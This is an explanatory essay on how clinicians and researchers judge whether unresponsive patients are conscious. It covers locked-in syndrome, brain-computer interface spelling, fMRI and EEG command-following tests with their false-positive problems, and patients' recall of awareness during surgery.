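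Philippe Vigand, a French publishing executive, also had trouble getting doctors to recognise that he was conscious after two months in a coma in 1990. His wife noticed that he blinked in reply to her, but she struggled to convince them. When a speech therapist, Philippe Van Eeckhout, tested his gag reflex, Vigand bit him, and grinned when Van Eeckhout swore. When asked what two plus two made, Vigand blinked four times. The first sentence he spelled was "my feet hurt". His wife wrote half of their book, so parts of his account do not rest on his memory alone.

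Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of *Elle*, had a stroke in December 1995, after which he could move only his left eyelid. He composed each passage of *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* in his head and then blinked to choose letters as an assistant recited the alphabet. He must have been conscious and also able to hold a passage in memory for much longer than the few seconds a yes-or-no answer takes.

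### Why clinicians accept that these patients are conscious

The strongest evidence is that the patients answer. A person who blinks four times when asked for two plus two has understood the question, since a reflex would not produce the right answer, and a person who spells out a complaint has raised a subject unprompted. Formal tests also support this. Schnakers and colleagues adapted tests of attention, memory, reasoning and language for eye responses and gave them to six locked-in patients and 40 healthy adults. The scores did not differ significantly. With only six patients, the comparison could have missed a moderate deficit, and other results are more mixed. New and Thomas tested a patient six months after a basilar stroke and found slowed thinking and mild trouble learning new verbal information, most of which improved over the next two years. When Svernling and colleagues asked four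 patients to rate their memory from 0 to 100, two rated it 100, one 71 and one 43, compared with an average of 76 for Swedish stroke patients.

The answers must be the patient's own. Doctors long thought that Rom Houben, a Belgian injured in a car crash, was in a vegetative state, until brain imaging led neurologists to diagnose locked-in syndrome in 2006. He then appeared to type fluent messages while a helper held his hand, a discredited technique called facilitated communication, and researchers who evaluated him disputed that he was the author. The imaging was separate evidence, so doubts about the messages did not show that he was unconscious.

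Brain activity gives a second line of evidence. Positron emission tomography (PET) shows how much glucose each part of the brain is using. Gosseries and colleagues report preliminary PET studies in which no area of the cortex was significantly less active in locked-in patients than in healthy people of the same age, while patients in a vegetative state had much lower activity overall. Shortly after the injury, locked-in patients also had unusually high activity in the amygdala, which is active in fear. Gosseries and colleagues take this as a sign of terror at being trapped. This is only a reasonable guess, because the amygdala responds to many things besides fear.

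Patients' later testimony is the third line of evidence, and the only evidence about what they experienced in the months before anyone recognised that they were conscious. How much of the evidence would remain if a locked-in patient also had anterograde amnesia? The combination is anatomically possible, because the basilar artery divides at its end into the arteries that supply much of the hippocampus, which people need to form new lasting memories.

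The patient could still communicate, but more simply. They could look up on command, do a small sum and say whether a foot hurt. The examiner would have to explain the code again at each visit, and the patient would struggle with questions about the date or yesterday's visitors. To spell out long sentences, they would need a partner to write down the letters. A doctor might reasonably conclude that such a patient had poor cognition, but could hardly conclude that they were unconscious.

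The brain scan would also remain as evidence, though it is weaker by itself. Researchers know what a conscious person's cortex looks like in a scanner because they have scanned people who could say that they were conscious. They can compare those scans with one from a patient who cannot speak, but inferring consciousness this way is safest when the patient also answers questions.

If Tavalaro had been amnesic, she could have told the therapist in 1973 that she was awake, but she could not have testified about the previous six years. Her family would have had to infer her earlier state from the lesion. If it had not changed, and she was awake and in pain in 1973, she had probably been awake and in pain in 1970 too. This argument seems good and does not depend on memory, but someone who holds the constitutive claim has to reject it.

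### When no movement is left

In the complete locked-in state, patients cannot give any of the responses that a bedside examination relies on. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, note that total paralysis of the eyes prevents even the detection of consciousness. Adama and Bogdan (2025), in *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG*, point out that there is no "ground truth", meaning no independent fact about whether the patient is conscious at a given moment against which to check a new test. They therefore built a score from several features of the EEG, including its complexity.

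The main reason to think patients with late ALS are conscious is that they were recently communicating with their eyes. The disease mainly destroys the cells that control movement, so it would be strange if experience stopped along with the last eye movement. This argument is weakened somewhat because ALS is sometimes accompanied by degeneration of the frontal and temporal lobes. It may not apply after a sudden stroke, since the patient may not have communicated at all since the stroke. *Detecting consciousness in a totally locked-in patient* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how Caroline Schnakers used a bedside EEG to find consciousness in a 21-year-old woman whom a stroke had left in a coma-like state.

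The boundary also depends on how carefully people look for remaining movement. Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*, worked with four patients who could no longer use an eye tracker. Electrodes near the eyes still detected faint voluntary movements, which the patients used to select letters and form complete sentences as a system read the options aloud.

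In 2017 a team led by the neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer reported going beyond this boundary. They asked people with ALS to answer questions by thinking "yes" or "no", and measured changes in blood oxygen in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Disabled World's *Brain-Computer Interface Restores Communication to Disabled* (2017) presented the result as a breakthrough, and BioEdge's *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* repeated the finding that the participants were "happy". The journal, *PLOS Biology*, retracted the paper in 2019, after the German Research Foundation found that Birbaumer and his colleague Ujwal Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct in the work. Both disputed the finding. The paper is no longer evidence that these patients were conscious or happy, though the retraction does not show that they weren't. There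 is better evidence about the mood of people who can still move their eyes. About half of the 44 in the French survey called their mood good.

### The man who spelled with a tone

Birbaumer and Chaudhary also co-wrote the most important later study. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man born in 1985 with a fast-progressing form of ALS. He became unable to use an eye tracker in August 2017 and a system based on faint eye signals in February 2019. Foreseeing this, he had used eye movements to consent to an implant while he still could. In March 2019 surgeons placed two grids of 64 electrodes each in the parts of his cortex that plan and control movement.

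For almost three months, the team asked him to answer with his old eye movements and to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, but found no signal they could decode. On day 86 they used a computer to turn the firing rate of a few brain cells into a tone, higher for faster firing, and asked him to match it to a target. He could shift the tone on the first attempt. By day 106 he was holding it high for "yes" and low for "no" as a synthetic voice offered him groups of letters and then single letters.

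Between days 106 and 462 the team worked with him on 135 days. He matched the tone correctly in 87 per cent of the trials that preceded spelling. On 28 days he did too poorly to start spelling, on 63 he spelled nothing intelligible, and on 44 he spelled intelligible messages at about one character a minute. For comparison, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports 56 words a minute from a man with ALS who can still attempt slurred speech.

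Three of the paper's authors judged which output was intelligible, and given the earlier retraction, outside judges would have been better. But the messages are hard to explain as wishful reading. The speller had 30 options, including spaces and commands, and random choices would practically never produce "kein shirt aber socken" (no shirt but socks), a request about what to wear at night. The patient asked for a head massage, goulash soup, a beer through his feeding tube and an album by the band Tool, played loud. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him. He wrote to some of the researchers in English because German was not their first language. These messages draw on memories of particular people and on tastes he had before he was ill.

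Whether he was completely locked in is less certain. The team reanalysed the recordings from around his eyes and found slight differences between "yes" and "no" when they averaged tens of trials. Chaudhary and colleagues concede that a more sensitive method might have revealed some remaining control. The differences were too unreliable for him to use, and he met the usual working definition, which is having no means of communication left. The Wyss Center's *completely locked in man uses brain computer interface to communicate* stated on publication that the study had been going for more than two years.

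### Results from 2025 and 2026

An implant requires brain surgery, so several groups have tried electrodes on the scalp. *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (Liu, Racz and colleagues, 2025) describes work in 2024 with a 58-year-old man with ALS. He learned to strengthen certain brain rhythms for "yes" ("make it noisy") and let them settle for "no" ("make it clean"), while a tone indicated the computer's current estimate of his answer. The researchers asked him general knowledge questions, such as whether a year has 1,000 days, and questions about his care.

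He did better than chance on general knowledge questions in the second and third of four sessions, but not in the first and last. He did well on questions about his care in all three sessions that included them, with a perfect score in the last. Liu and colleagues suggest that he tried harder when the question mattered to him, but the scoring may also explain the difference. Nobody knew the right answers to the care questions in advance, so a caretaker rated how confident they were in each of his answers, and the researchers counted a high rating as correct. A plausible wrong answer would therefore have counted as correct. There were also only 13 care questions in total. The perfect session had four, and a person guessing "yes" or "no" would get all four right one time in 16. The general knowledge questions are the fairer test, and their results are mixed. No clinician had formally diagnosed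 the complete locked-in state.

In *EEG-Based Framework for Reflexive and Perceptual Assessment in CLIS* (2025), another group describes a similar experience over a longer period. They worked for ten months with one completely locked-in patient, whose EEG varied so much that performance was unpredictable, and concluded that the state of consciousness of such patients remains uncertain. Researchers also disagree on how many successes there have been. Liu and colleagues count only the 2022 implant before their own work, whereas Adama and Bogdan also accept an earlier study that used vibrations on the skin and reported accuracies of up to 90 per cent.

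The clearest progress has been in people who can still move a little. Jude, Haro and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding intended speech with an intracortical brain-computer interface*, decoded the intended speech of a locked-in, ventilator-dependent person with ALS. Earlier speech implants had worked in people who could still make sounds and move their mouths. A Dutch woman has had an implant since November 2015. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that she produces a "click" by trying to tap her fingers, and examines whether she can also use the device at night. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that she used it independently at home for about seven years. As her eye control declined, the implant went from a supplement to her only means of communication, according to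 *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*.

### Does purposeful thought fade?

To explain years of failed attempts to reach completely locked-in patients, Andrea Kübler and Birbaumer suggested in 2008 that intentions might die out if they never have any effect. People learn to pursue goals because doing so has effects, as when a thirsty person asks for water and gets it, but a completely paralysed person's intentions have none. The proposed process resembles what psychologists call extinction, in which animals and people stop doing things that are never rewarded. *Eye-Tracking and BCI Integration for Assistive Communication in Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) cites the idea as a possible reason for poor results after a long gap in communication, and as an argument for introducing a brain–computer interface before the eyes fail.

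The man with the implant is the best evidence against the hypothesis. He asked for things, planned evenings with his son and suggested improvements to the software, although he had no movement he could use. His results also show that a failed session proves little. If the team had given up on day 85, his case would have seemed to support the hypothesis. He produced nothing intelligible on two thirds of the session days, and it is not credible that his purposes vanished on those days and returned on the others. Chaudhary and colleagues list more ordinary reasons for failure, such as disturbed sleep, a shortened attention span, and damage from the disease to the cells that the electrodes record.

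But he had been out of contact for only about five months when he began to spell. His case is evidence against the idea that purpose disappears soon after movement does, but it is weak evidence about someone who has been cut off for years. The Dutch woman's case doesn't help with that question either, because she had her implant before her eyes failed. Tavalaro's case is more relevant, because her attempts to communicate failed for about six years and she still began using the letter board when it became available. However, she could move her eyes and feel them move, so she never completely lost the ability to act, and one survivor's case cannot show what usually happens.

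The hypothesis is about intentions. A patient who had stopped forming them would fail every test that requires an answer, but might still hear the radio or feel a sore heel, since neither depends on intending anything.

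## Unresponsive brain-injured patients who follow commands in a scanner

Doctors have fewer ways to detect awareness in patients in a vegetative state than in locked-in patients. Vegetative patients open their eyes but do not look up when asked, and most had no chance to agree on a signal before the injury. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked one such patient to perform mental tasks, which require no movement.

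### Tennis and a walk through the house

The patient was a 23-year-old woman with a severe brain injury from a traffic accident five months earlier. Owen's team put her in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. Several times, they asked her to imagine playing tennis for about 30 seconds and then rest. They also asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house.

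Healthy people use partly different brain regions for the two tasks. Imagining tennis engages the supplementary motor area, which lies near the top of the frontal lobe and helps plan movements. Imagining a walk through a house engages parts of the parietal and premotor cortex, as well as the parahippocampal gyrus, which lies on the underside of the temporal lobe and responds to places. The woman's brain showed the same contrast, and Hawkins describes her activity as indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers.

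Owen's team concluded that she was conscious. To produce this pattern, she apparently had to understand the instruction, keep it in mind after the voice stopped and go on imagining until it was time to rest. Speech processing alone would have been much weaker evidence. In 2005 Schiff and colleagues had found that stories read by relatives activated language networks in minimally conscious patients much as they did in healthy people, but those patients only had to listen. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* does not classify patients as having cognitive motor dissociation if their brains process language without evidence of conscious processing.

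In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others reported using the same two tasks with 54 patients. Five produced the right activity on command: four of the 23 diagnosed as vegetative and one of the 31 diagnosed as minimally conscious. Reviews often give the result as about 10 per cent of vegetative patients, but that is the rate for the whole group. Bedside examiners had also missed some signs of awareness. Hawkins mentions a patient with a vegetative diagnosis who responded in the scanner and then met the criteria for the minimally conscious state on a more rigorous examination.

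The team asked one of the five patients yes-or-no questions, such as whether his father had a particular name. They told him to answer by imagining one of the scenes for "yes" and the other for "no". He answered five of six questions correctly, and his brain showed no usable activity after the last one. Someone guessing would get five out of five right one time in 32. At the bedside, nobody could get an answer from him. Like a locked-in patient's blinks, his answers required working memory and old knowledge, such as his father's name, but no new memory lasting until the next day.

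### The 2024 study of 353 patients

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) pooled data that six centres collected between 2006 and 2023. Staff examined 353 adults with the standard bedside scale and tested each of them with fMRI, EEG or both within seven days. The tasks included imagining playing tennis, imagining opening and closing a hand, and trying to open and close a hand. The bedside examiners did not know the results of the brain tests, and computers scored the recordings, which made wishful interpretation less likely.

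Of the 241 patients who neither obeyed commands at the bedside nor spoke intelligibly, 60 (25 per cent) followed commands on a test that measured their brain activity. Of the 112 who did obey or speak, only 43 (38 per cent) passed the same kind of test.

| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Followed commands in brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious state, "minus" form | 101 | 32 (32%) |
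| Minimally conscious state, "plus" form | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The 25 per cent is the share with covert consciousness among all 241 patients, 101 of whom were minimally conscious and so already showed some sign of awareness. Among those who showed none, the figure was one in five. People often quote the 25 per cent as if it applied to vegetative patients alone, and Hawkins gives "up to 1 in 4" for them.

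Even that is not an estimate of how common the condition is. The patients with older injuries had survived long enough to take part and had access to a specialised centre, often because a caregiver had enrolled them. The rate also ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the centres differed in their tasks, analyses and patients.

Pass rates also varied widely with the tests used. Among the unresponsive patients, 18 per cent of those who had only fMRI passed, compared with 13 per cent of those who had only EEG and 46 per cent of those who had both. Taking both tests gives a patient two chances to pass, but also two chances of a false positive. More worryingly, the two methods agreed hardly better than chance, with kappa coefficients of 0.02 to 0.04 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two insensitive tests of the same ability would often disagree, but they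 should still agree more than these did. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness fluctuated between tests, or that fMRI and EEG measure somewhat different things.

### What a negative result means

The brain tests missed 69 of the 112 visibly responsive patients (62 per cent), although an examiner had seen or heard them respond. Those missed included 18 of the 35 who had emerged from the minimally conscious state, people who could use everyday objects properly or answer simple questions correctly. Some healthy volunteers also fail. In the centres' earlier trials, each with 5 to 16 volunteers, 70 to 100 per cent passed.

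Bodien and colleagues offer two explanations for why a scan can miss patients who are able to follow commands. A patient in the scanner has to keep a task going for minutes, which demands more memory, attention and persistence than a single squeeze of the hand. The researchers also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, accepting that they would miss some patients.

A rough calculation shows how little a negative result should change a doctor's mind. Suppose that out of 200 unresponsive patients, 100 can follow commands and 100 cannot, and that the test detects 38 per cent of the first group and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the second. It will then return 157 negative results, of which 62, or 39 per cent, come from patients who can follow commands. A doctor who initially put a patient's chance of being able to follow commands at 50 per cent should therefore lower it only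 to 39 per cent after a negative result. A positive result would justify raising it to 88 per cent, because 38 of the 43 positives would be correct.

The 38 per cent may not apply to unresponsive patients. Those with more extensive brain damage would probably pass less often, while those with a healthy cortex and a damaged motor pathway might pass more often. If it does apply, a 25 per cent pass rate would mean that about 60 per cent of the unresponsive group could follow commands, assuming a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 15 per cent, the share would be a little over 40 per cent. The true share is very uncertain, but it could easily be well above a quarter.

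In 1994 an American task force of several medical societies stated that patients in a persistent vegetative state are "unaware and insensate". Hawkins thinks doctors should now presume that every such patient is conscious, whatever a scan shows, and strongly consider pain relief for all of them, but weigh it against the need to keep them alert enough to recover. That seems a reasonable reaction to a negative scan, because the tests often miss people whom an examiner can see responding.

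### How often the tests find a response to nothing

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues directly measured false positives in EEG tests in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (2026). They took recordings of patients who had received no commands, assigned made-up command times to each recording, and ran ten published analyses to look for responses. Because the patients had no commands to follow, every positive result was false.

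In the first set, drawn from 974 patients, seven of the analyses gave positive results for 0 to 6.9 per cent. The other three gave positive results for 14 to 23 per cent, and did about as badly on 730 new patients. These three also gave positive results for 12 to 27 per cent of people in a coma a day after cardiac arrest.

The highest rate in the first set came from a 2011 test that compares the strength of brain waves at different frequencies. The test treated overlapping estimates from the same stretch of EEG as independent, and so underestimated how much the signal varies by itself. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the test flagged 0.8 per cent of the new patients and still detected imagined movement in 93 per cent of sessions with stroke patients. Repeating a test creates a separate problem because it can increase the share of patients flagged, which in one analysis rose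 from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven.

Some of the centres in the 2024 study also compared the strength of brain waves, so their results may include false positives. But a false-positive rate of 23 per cent at every centre would have produced about 23 positives among the 101 unresponsive patients who had only EEG, and there were 13. The fMRI results do not depend on these analyses.

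The findings matter more for studies with very high success rates. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026) reported significant results for imagined movement in 73.8 per cent of its patients, 11 of whom had locked-in syndrome. Its rule for admitting patients to further training was one of the three with high false-positive rates, and its rate was 22 per cent. The rate fell to 2.3 per cent when Gorenshtein and colleagues added a comparison with randomly relabelled data, which du Bois and colleagues had used elsewhere in their evaluation. The exact figure is uncertain because a second attempt to program the rule from the published description gave very different results.

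### Columbia's controllable tone

Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University has concentrated on EEG because intensive-care units already use it. In a 2019 study, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, the team analysed recordings from 104 unresponsive patients who had heard instructions to move their hands. In about 15 per cent of them, brain activity differed between the instructions to move and to stop. When Gorenshtein and colleagues tested this method, its false-positive rate was 6.9 per cent in the first set of patients and 3.4 per cent in the second, close to the intended 5 per cent.

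In 2026 the team published a study in the journal *Brain* in which unresponsive patients could hear the effect of their own brain activity. Columbia's announcement, *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), describes the procedure. The patient hears beeps through headphones, and a recorded voice asks them to change the beeps' frequency by trying to open and close their hands. As they try, a bedside computer analyses their EEG and adjusts the beeps. The voice encourages them when the beeps change and congratulates them when they reach the target.

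The team tested 41 patients within days of a brain injury. Lenz (2026) reports in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* that 13 of them controlled the tone. That is 32 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 47 per cent. "Frequency" could mean the pitch of the beeps or their pace. Lenz describes a change of pace, but in the team's earlier pilot, pitch and pace rose and fell together.

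Columbia did not give the threshold for success when it announced the result, but it did say that every patient who passed a separate examination for cognitive motor dissociation also controlled the tone. This is encouraging, though if that examination was the team's usual EEG test, the two tests could share some of the same errors.

In the pilot, reported in *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting*, Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) asked people to keep opening and closing the right hand to make beeps faster, and to stop to make them slower. Each period lasted a random 15 to 50 seconds. The computer nudged the beeps towards the correct speed during training, but not in the final ten-minute session. The researchers then calculated the correlation between what the computer detected and what the person had been asked to do. To succeed, a person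 needed a higher correlation than those from 1,000 versions of the computer model built from shuffled data, at a significance level of 0.001.

In the pilot, all five healthy volunteers succeeded, as did five of 14 visibly conscious patients, including one with quadriplegia who made no hand movement. None of the four unconscious patients did. The unresponsive patients in the 2026 study did about as well as the pilot's conscious patients. The team may have improved the system since then, or some of the 13 successes may be false positives.

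The pilot's figures give some reason to worry about false positives. The shuffled models had correlations of almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.01. The 13 patients who failed had correlations between −0.23 and 0.03, and 12 of them were negative. Correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 in the wrong direction evidently arose without any control of the tone, so the shuffled models underestimated how large a correlation could arise by chance. This is probably because the computer took overlapping one-second samples ten times a second, and shuffling them removed the slow drifts of a real EEG. The best patient's correlation of 0.64 is still convincing, but the lowest that counted as a success, 0.16, is not. If the 2026 study used the same threshold, it matters how many of its 13 successes had similarly low correlations.

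### Could the response be automatic?

Hearing a word can activate related parts of the brain without any decision by the listener. "Kick", for example, can engage areas that control the leg. Soon after Owen's paper appeared, critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have done something similar in his patient, without her imagining anything.

Owen's team replied that an automatic response to a word should fade within seconds, whereas the patient's continued through each 30-second period. When they played a healthy volunteer sentences that mentioned tennis but gave no instruction, the sustained activity did not appear. They tested only one volunteer, but the result counts against the objection. The patient's brain also responded differently to the two instructions, in the regions that healthy people use for each, so a general increase in alertness could not explain her responses.

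The man who answered questions is harder for the critics to explain. The scene he had to imagine depended on the correct answer and on a code he had just learned, and nothing in a question about his father's name suggests tennis. An automatic process would have had to retrieve the name, compare it with the one in the question, use the code to select the right scene and sustain the imagery. Such a process is conceivable, but it would do almost everything that people ordinarily do consciously when they answer a question.

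Columbia's pilot rules out the simplest version of the objection in another way. The instructions to keep going and to stop both mentioned opening and closing the right hand, so an automatic response to those words should have occurred in both conditions.

*Effects of motor imagery brain-computer interface task on quantitative EEG features* leaves more room for doubt. Patients saw a virtual reality scene and heard music and other sounds while they were supposed to imagine moving. The researchers concede that in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the change in the EEG may largely have been a response to the sights and sounds. They had not shown anyone the same scene without the instruction. A comparison with rest can show that someone is engaged in a task, but it is poor evidence of what they are imagining. The corrected test that distinguished the task from rest in 93 per cent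 of stroke patients' sessions could tell imagined left-hand from right-hand movement in only 4 per cent of a different group of stroke patients.

Doctors already treat a patient who squeezes a hand on request as conscious, and it is hard to see why following a request should count for less when the evidence comes from the brain. Someone could object that a patient might follow an instruction without being conscious, as a sleepwalker might, but the same objection would apply to the hand squeeze. The scanner test's higher error rate is a reason to repeat the test and judge the results by a rule that accounts for the repetition.

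### What recovered patients remember

Some patients who do not respond at the bedside later regain speech, and researchers can then ask them whether they heard the instructions. Few published answers exist. Hawkins describes one from a 2011 fMRI study by Bardin and colleagues, in which three patients showed no command-following in the scanner. One of them later emerged from the minimally conscious state and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

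If she was right, the scan failed to detect that she was conscious, and the mistake became known only because she remembered the test. But she is one patient, and she could have learned about the test from her family or the staff. Her report would be more persuasive if it included details that nobody had told her.

Researchers have mostly followed these patients to see how well they recover. In Columbia's 2019 study, seven of the 16 patients with signs of command-following (44 per cent) could manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day after a year, compared with 12 of the 84 without them (14 per cent). The first group was therefore about three times as likely to reach this point. Hawkins describes it as more than four times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The comparison includes only 16 patients who passed the test. Lenz reports that patients who controlled the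 tone in 2026 also recovered consciousness and independence more often. Each study took place at a single hospital.

Better recovery among those who pass suggests that the tests detect something real about a patient's brain. As Gorenshtein and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the tests detect consciousness, because a less damaged brain could both pass and recover better. Patients' memories of the test would be more direct evidence, but the 2024 study collected bedside scores and brain recordings, not memories. Participants and families in the 2026 study told Columbia's researchers that the device was helpful and suggested adding a relative's voice, but Columbia's announcement includes no memories of the test itself.

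A recovered patient's lack of memories is weak evidence that they experienced nothing. After a serious head injury, people commonly have post-traumatic amnesia, during which they may talk and obey commands but form few lasting memories. Cardiac arrest deprives the brain of oxygen, and the hippocampus is among the parts most easily damaged. Patients in intensive care also often receive sedatives that interfere with memory. The same injury can therefore leave someone unable to respond during the test and unable to remember it afterwards. Columbia's pilot study repeated each instruction every ten seconds in case patients forgot it, so a person could pass while retaining almost nothing.

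Researchers could find out how weak this evidence is by interviewing recovered patients who had visibly obeyed commands in intensive care. Doctors already accept that those patients were conscious. If most of them remembered nothing of the examination months later, the same lack of memory in a patient who had responded only in the scanner would be almost no reason to think the scan was wrong.

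## Surgical patients who remember being awake

Few researchers have asked recovered brain-injured patients what they remember, but anaesthetists have asked tens of thousands of people the same question after surgery. In most studies where researchers question patients carefully, one or two in every thousand report remembering something from when they should have been unconscious. Sometimes a record of the operation confirms what they remember.

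### What patients report

The largest collection of cases comes from the fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), which gathered patients' reports of awareness in the UK and Ireland and published its results in 2014. In *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, Pandit, Wang and Andrade analyse 141 reports that a panel judged at least possibly genuine. Of these patients, 42 per cent remembered being unable to move and 41 per cent being unable to communicate. Fewer remembered voices or other noises (37 per cent), touch without pain (21 per cent), the insertion of the breathing tube (21 per cent), pain (18 per cent) or suffocation (11 per cent). Most memories were fragmentary, and the typical patient mentioned two of these experiences. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP5*, the vast majority of episodes lasted less than five minutes.

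In *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, Kuo, Lee and colleagues (2017) report what 16 patients at a Taiwanese hospital said. A 75-year-old man having spinal surgery heard hammering and wondered whether he had been given enough anaesthetic, but felt no pain. A 44-year-old woman with her eyes covered heard people talking and felt prodding near her stomach, and found it very frightening.

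Of the 138 NAP5 patients whose reports allowed a judgement, 65 showed no sign of having been distressed. A few were grateful to the staff they had overheard. Of those who were distressed, 67 per cent were upset mainly by the paralysis, and only 11 per cent complained of pain without mentioning paralysis. Two thought they had died. One patient, who felt no pain even from the incision, described "being alive only in the head" and compared it to lying in a crypt. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* suggests that patients recognised pain, whereas being unable to move was new to them.

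Many of these episodes happened before or after the surgery itself. Of the 125 that the panel could assign to a single phase, 59 occurred as the anaesthetic was taking effect, 43 while it was being maintained and 23 as the patient was coming round.

### Checking a memory against the operation

The panel compared each patient's account with the anaesthetic notes. One patient told the surgeon about overhearing a discussion of where to make the incision and quoted it word for word. The discussion had lasted a few seconds in the middle of the operation. Another patient reported a dream of lying paralysed but comfortable for a few minutes. The notes showed that the vaporiser, which supplies the anaesthetic gas, had been off for about that long.

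The first patient's memory is the better evidence because its content shows when the patient was awake, while the notes in the second case show only that the patient had an opportunity to wake. The lack of an obvious opportunity is also weak evidence against a report. In another chapter of *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, Cook and Pandit write that the panel found no cause for a quarter of the episodes that began during the maintenance of anaesthesia.

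Of the 300 reports the panel received, it judged 110 certain or probable, 31 possible and 12 unlikely. It could not assess another 19, which were too vague or confused about the order of events. Pandit and colleagues point out that a patient who really woke, with covered eyes and no idea what was happening, might also give such an account. Most of the remaining reports concerned sedation or drug errors, or were statements about operations long ago that nobody could check properly.

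Some people who report awareness never had a general anaesthetic. In an American registry, this was true of a third of the patients whose notes researchers examined. Their memories may be accurate, since a patient who has had sedation or a spinal injection can expect to hear people talking, but they were mistaken about the kind of anaesthetic they had.

False memories are harder to detect. Psychologists have used doctored photographs to persuade adults that they once took a hot-air balloon ride. Pandit and colleagues think that spontaneous reports of awareness are unlikely to arise this way, because nobody gives patients the sensory details needed to build a convincing story. This argument is a good defence of the report from the patient who quoted the surgeons, but it is less persuasive for someone who remembers only voices and a tube, which anyone could imagine after watching a hospital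 drama and waking with a sore throat.

Patients could also mistake a dream for awareness. Dreams are far more common. Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa questioned 300 patients in Oman for *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* (2024), and 23 reported dreams while one reported awareness. If 6 per cent of patients dream and 0.15 per cent remember being awake, one dreamer in 40 making this mistake would double the apparent rate of awareness. There is little sign that so many dreamers make it. The dreams are mostly pleasant, and the NAP5 panel found only one patient who seemed to have taken a vivid dream for awareness. The Taiwanese committee rejected three of 19 claims as more likely to be dreams. People can also mistake awareness for a dream. Nurses told a panicking NAP5 patient, who had felt stitching and choking, that it was a bad dream.

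### The Brice interview

In 1970 Brice, Hetherington and Utting published a short interview that most later studies have used in some form. The version in Kuo and colleagues has five questions:

1. *What is the last thing you remember before going to sleep?* A patient may remember the mask or a conversation in the anaesthetic room, and this answer keeps such memories separate from the operation.
2. *What is the first thing you remember on waking?* This marks the other end of the gap. Patients often hear voices in the recovery room, and may wrongly place them in the operating theatre.
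3. *Did you dream or have any other experiences while you were asleep?* The question invites any memory from the gap without suggesting that the patient woke up.
4. *What was the worst thing about the operation?* Someone who has not recognised an episode as awareness may still mention being unable to move.
5. *What was the next worst thing?* Pain or sickness afterwards may take first place, so a second answer gives other bad memories a chance to come out.

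Researchers usually repeat the interview, which reveals more cases. Sandin and colleagues interviewed 11,785 patients up to three times for a study published in 2000. They identified six cases of awareness in the recovery area, seven more after one to three days, and another five after one to two weeks. If they had stopped at the first interview, they would have reported a rate of about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 650.

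Patients may still be drowsy at the first interview. Pandit and colleagues also suggest that, because a patient who wakes during an operation regains consciousness at least twice, memory of the later awakening, which makes more sense to them, may interfere with memory of the earlier one until the later memory fades. A patient may also remember fragments without knowing where they belong. Aaen, who published an account of her own caesarean, had forgotten while awake that she was having one and thought she was being raped. She recalled the experience gradually over the following months.

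Repeated questions could instead encourage patients to invent memories. Pandit and colleagues say nobody knows whether Brice interviews ever do this. A late memory that matches a detail of the operation is unlikely to be invented, so researchers could investigate by comparing how often early and late memories match what happened.

### Why the rates differ so much

Published rates vary more than a hundredfold, largely because researchers find out about awareness in different ways. Deis, Schnetz and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness*, searched electronic records in which staff could flag "Intraoperative Recall", usually until shortly after the patient left the recovery unit. Kuo and colleagues' hospital sent a nurse within a day to ask each inpatient about problems, and used the Brice questions only with those who reported awareness. George Mashour's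 group in Michigan asked patients the next day whether they had any problems with the anaesthetic. NAP5 relied on patients to report awareness themselves, however long after surgery.

| How researchers learned of the awareness | Study | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff flagged it in the record | Deis and colleagues | 1 in 92,000 |
| Patients reported it unprompted | NAP5 | 1 in 19,600 |
| One general question the next day | Mashour's group | 1 in 6,300 |
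| A visit within a day, then Brice questions for those who complained | Kuo and colleagues | 1 in 3,800 |
| Brice interviews up to three times | Sandin and colleagues | 1 in 650 |

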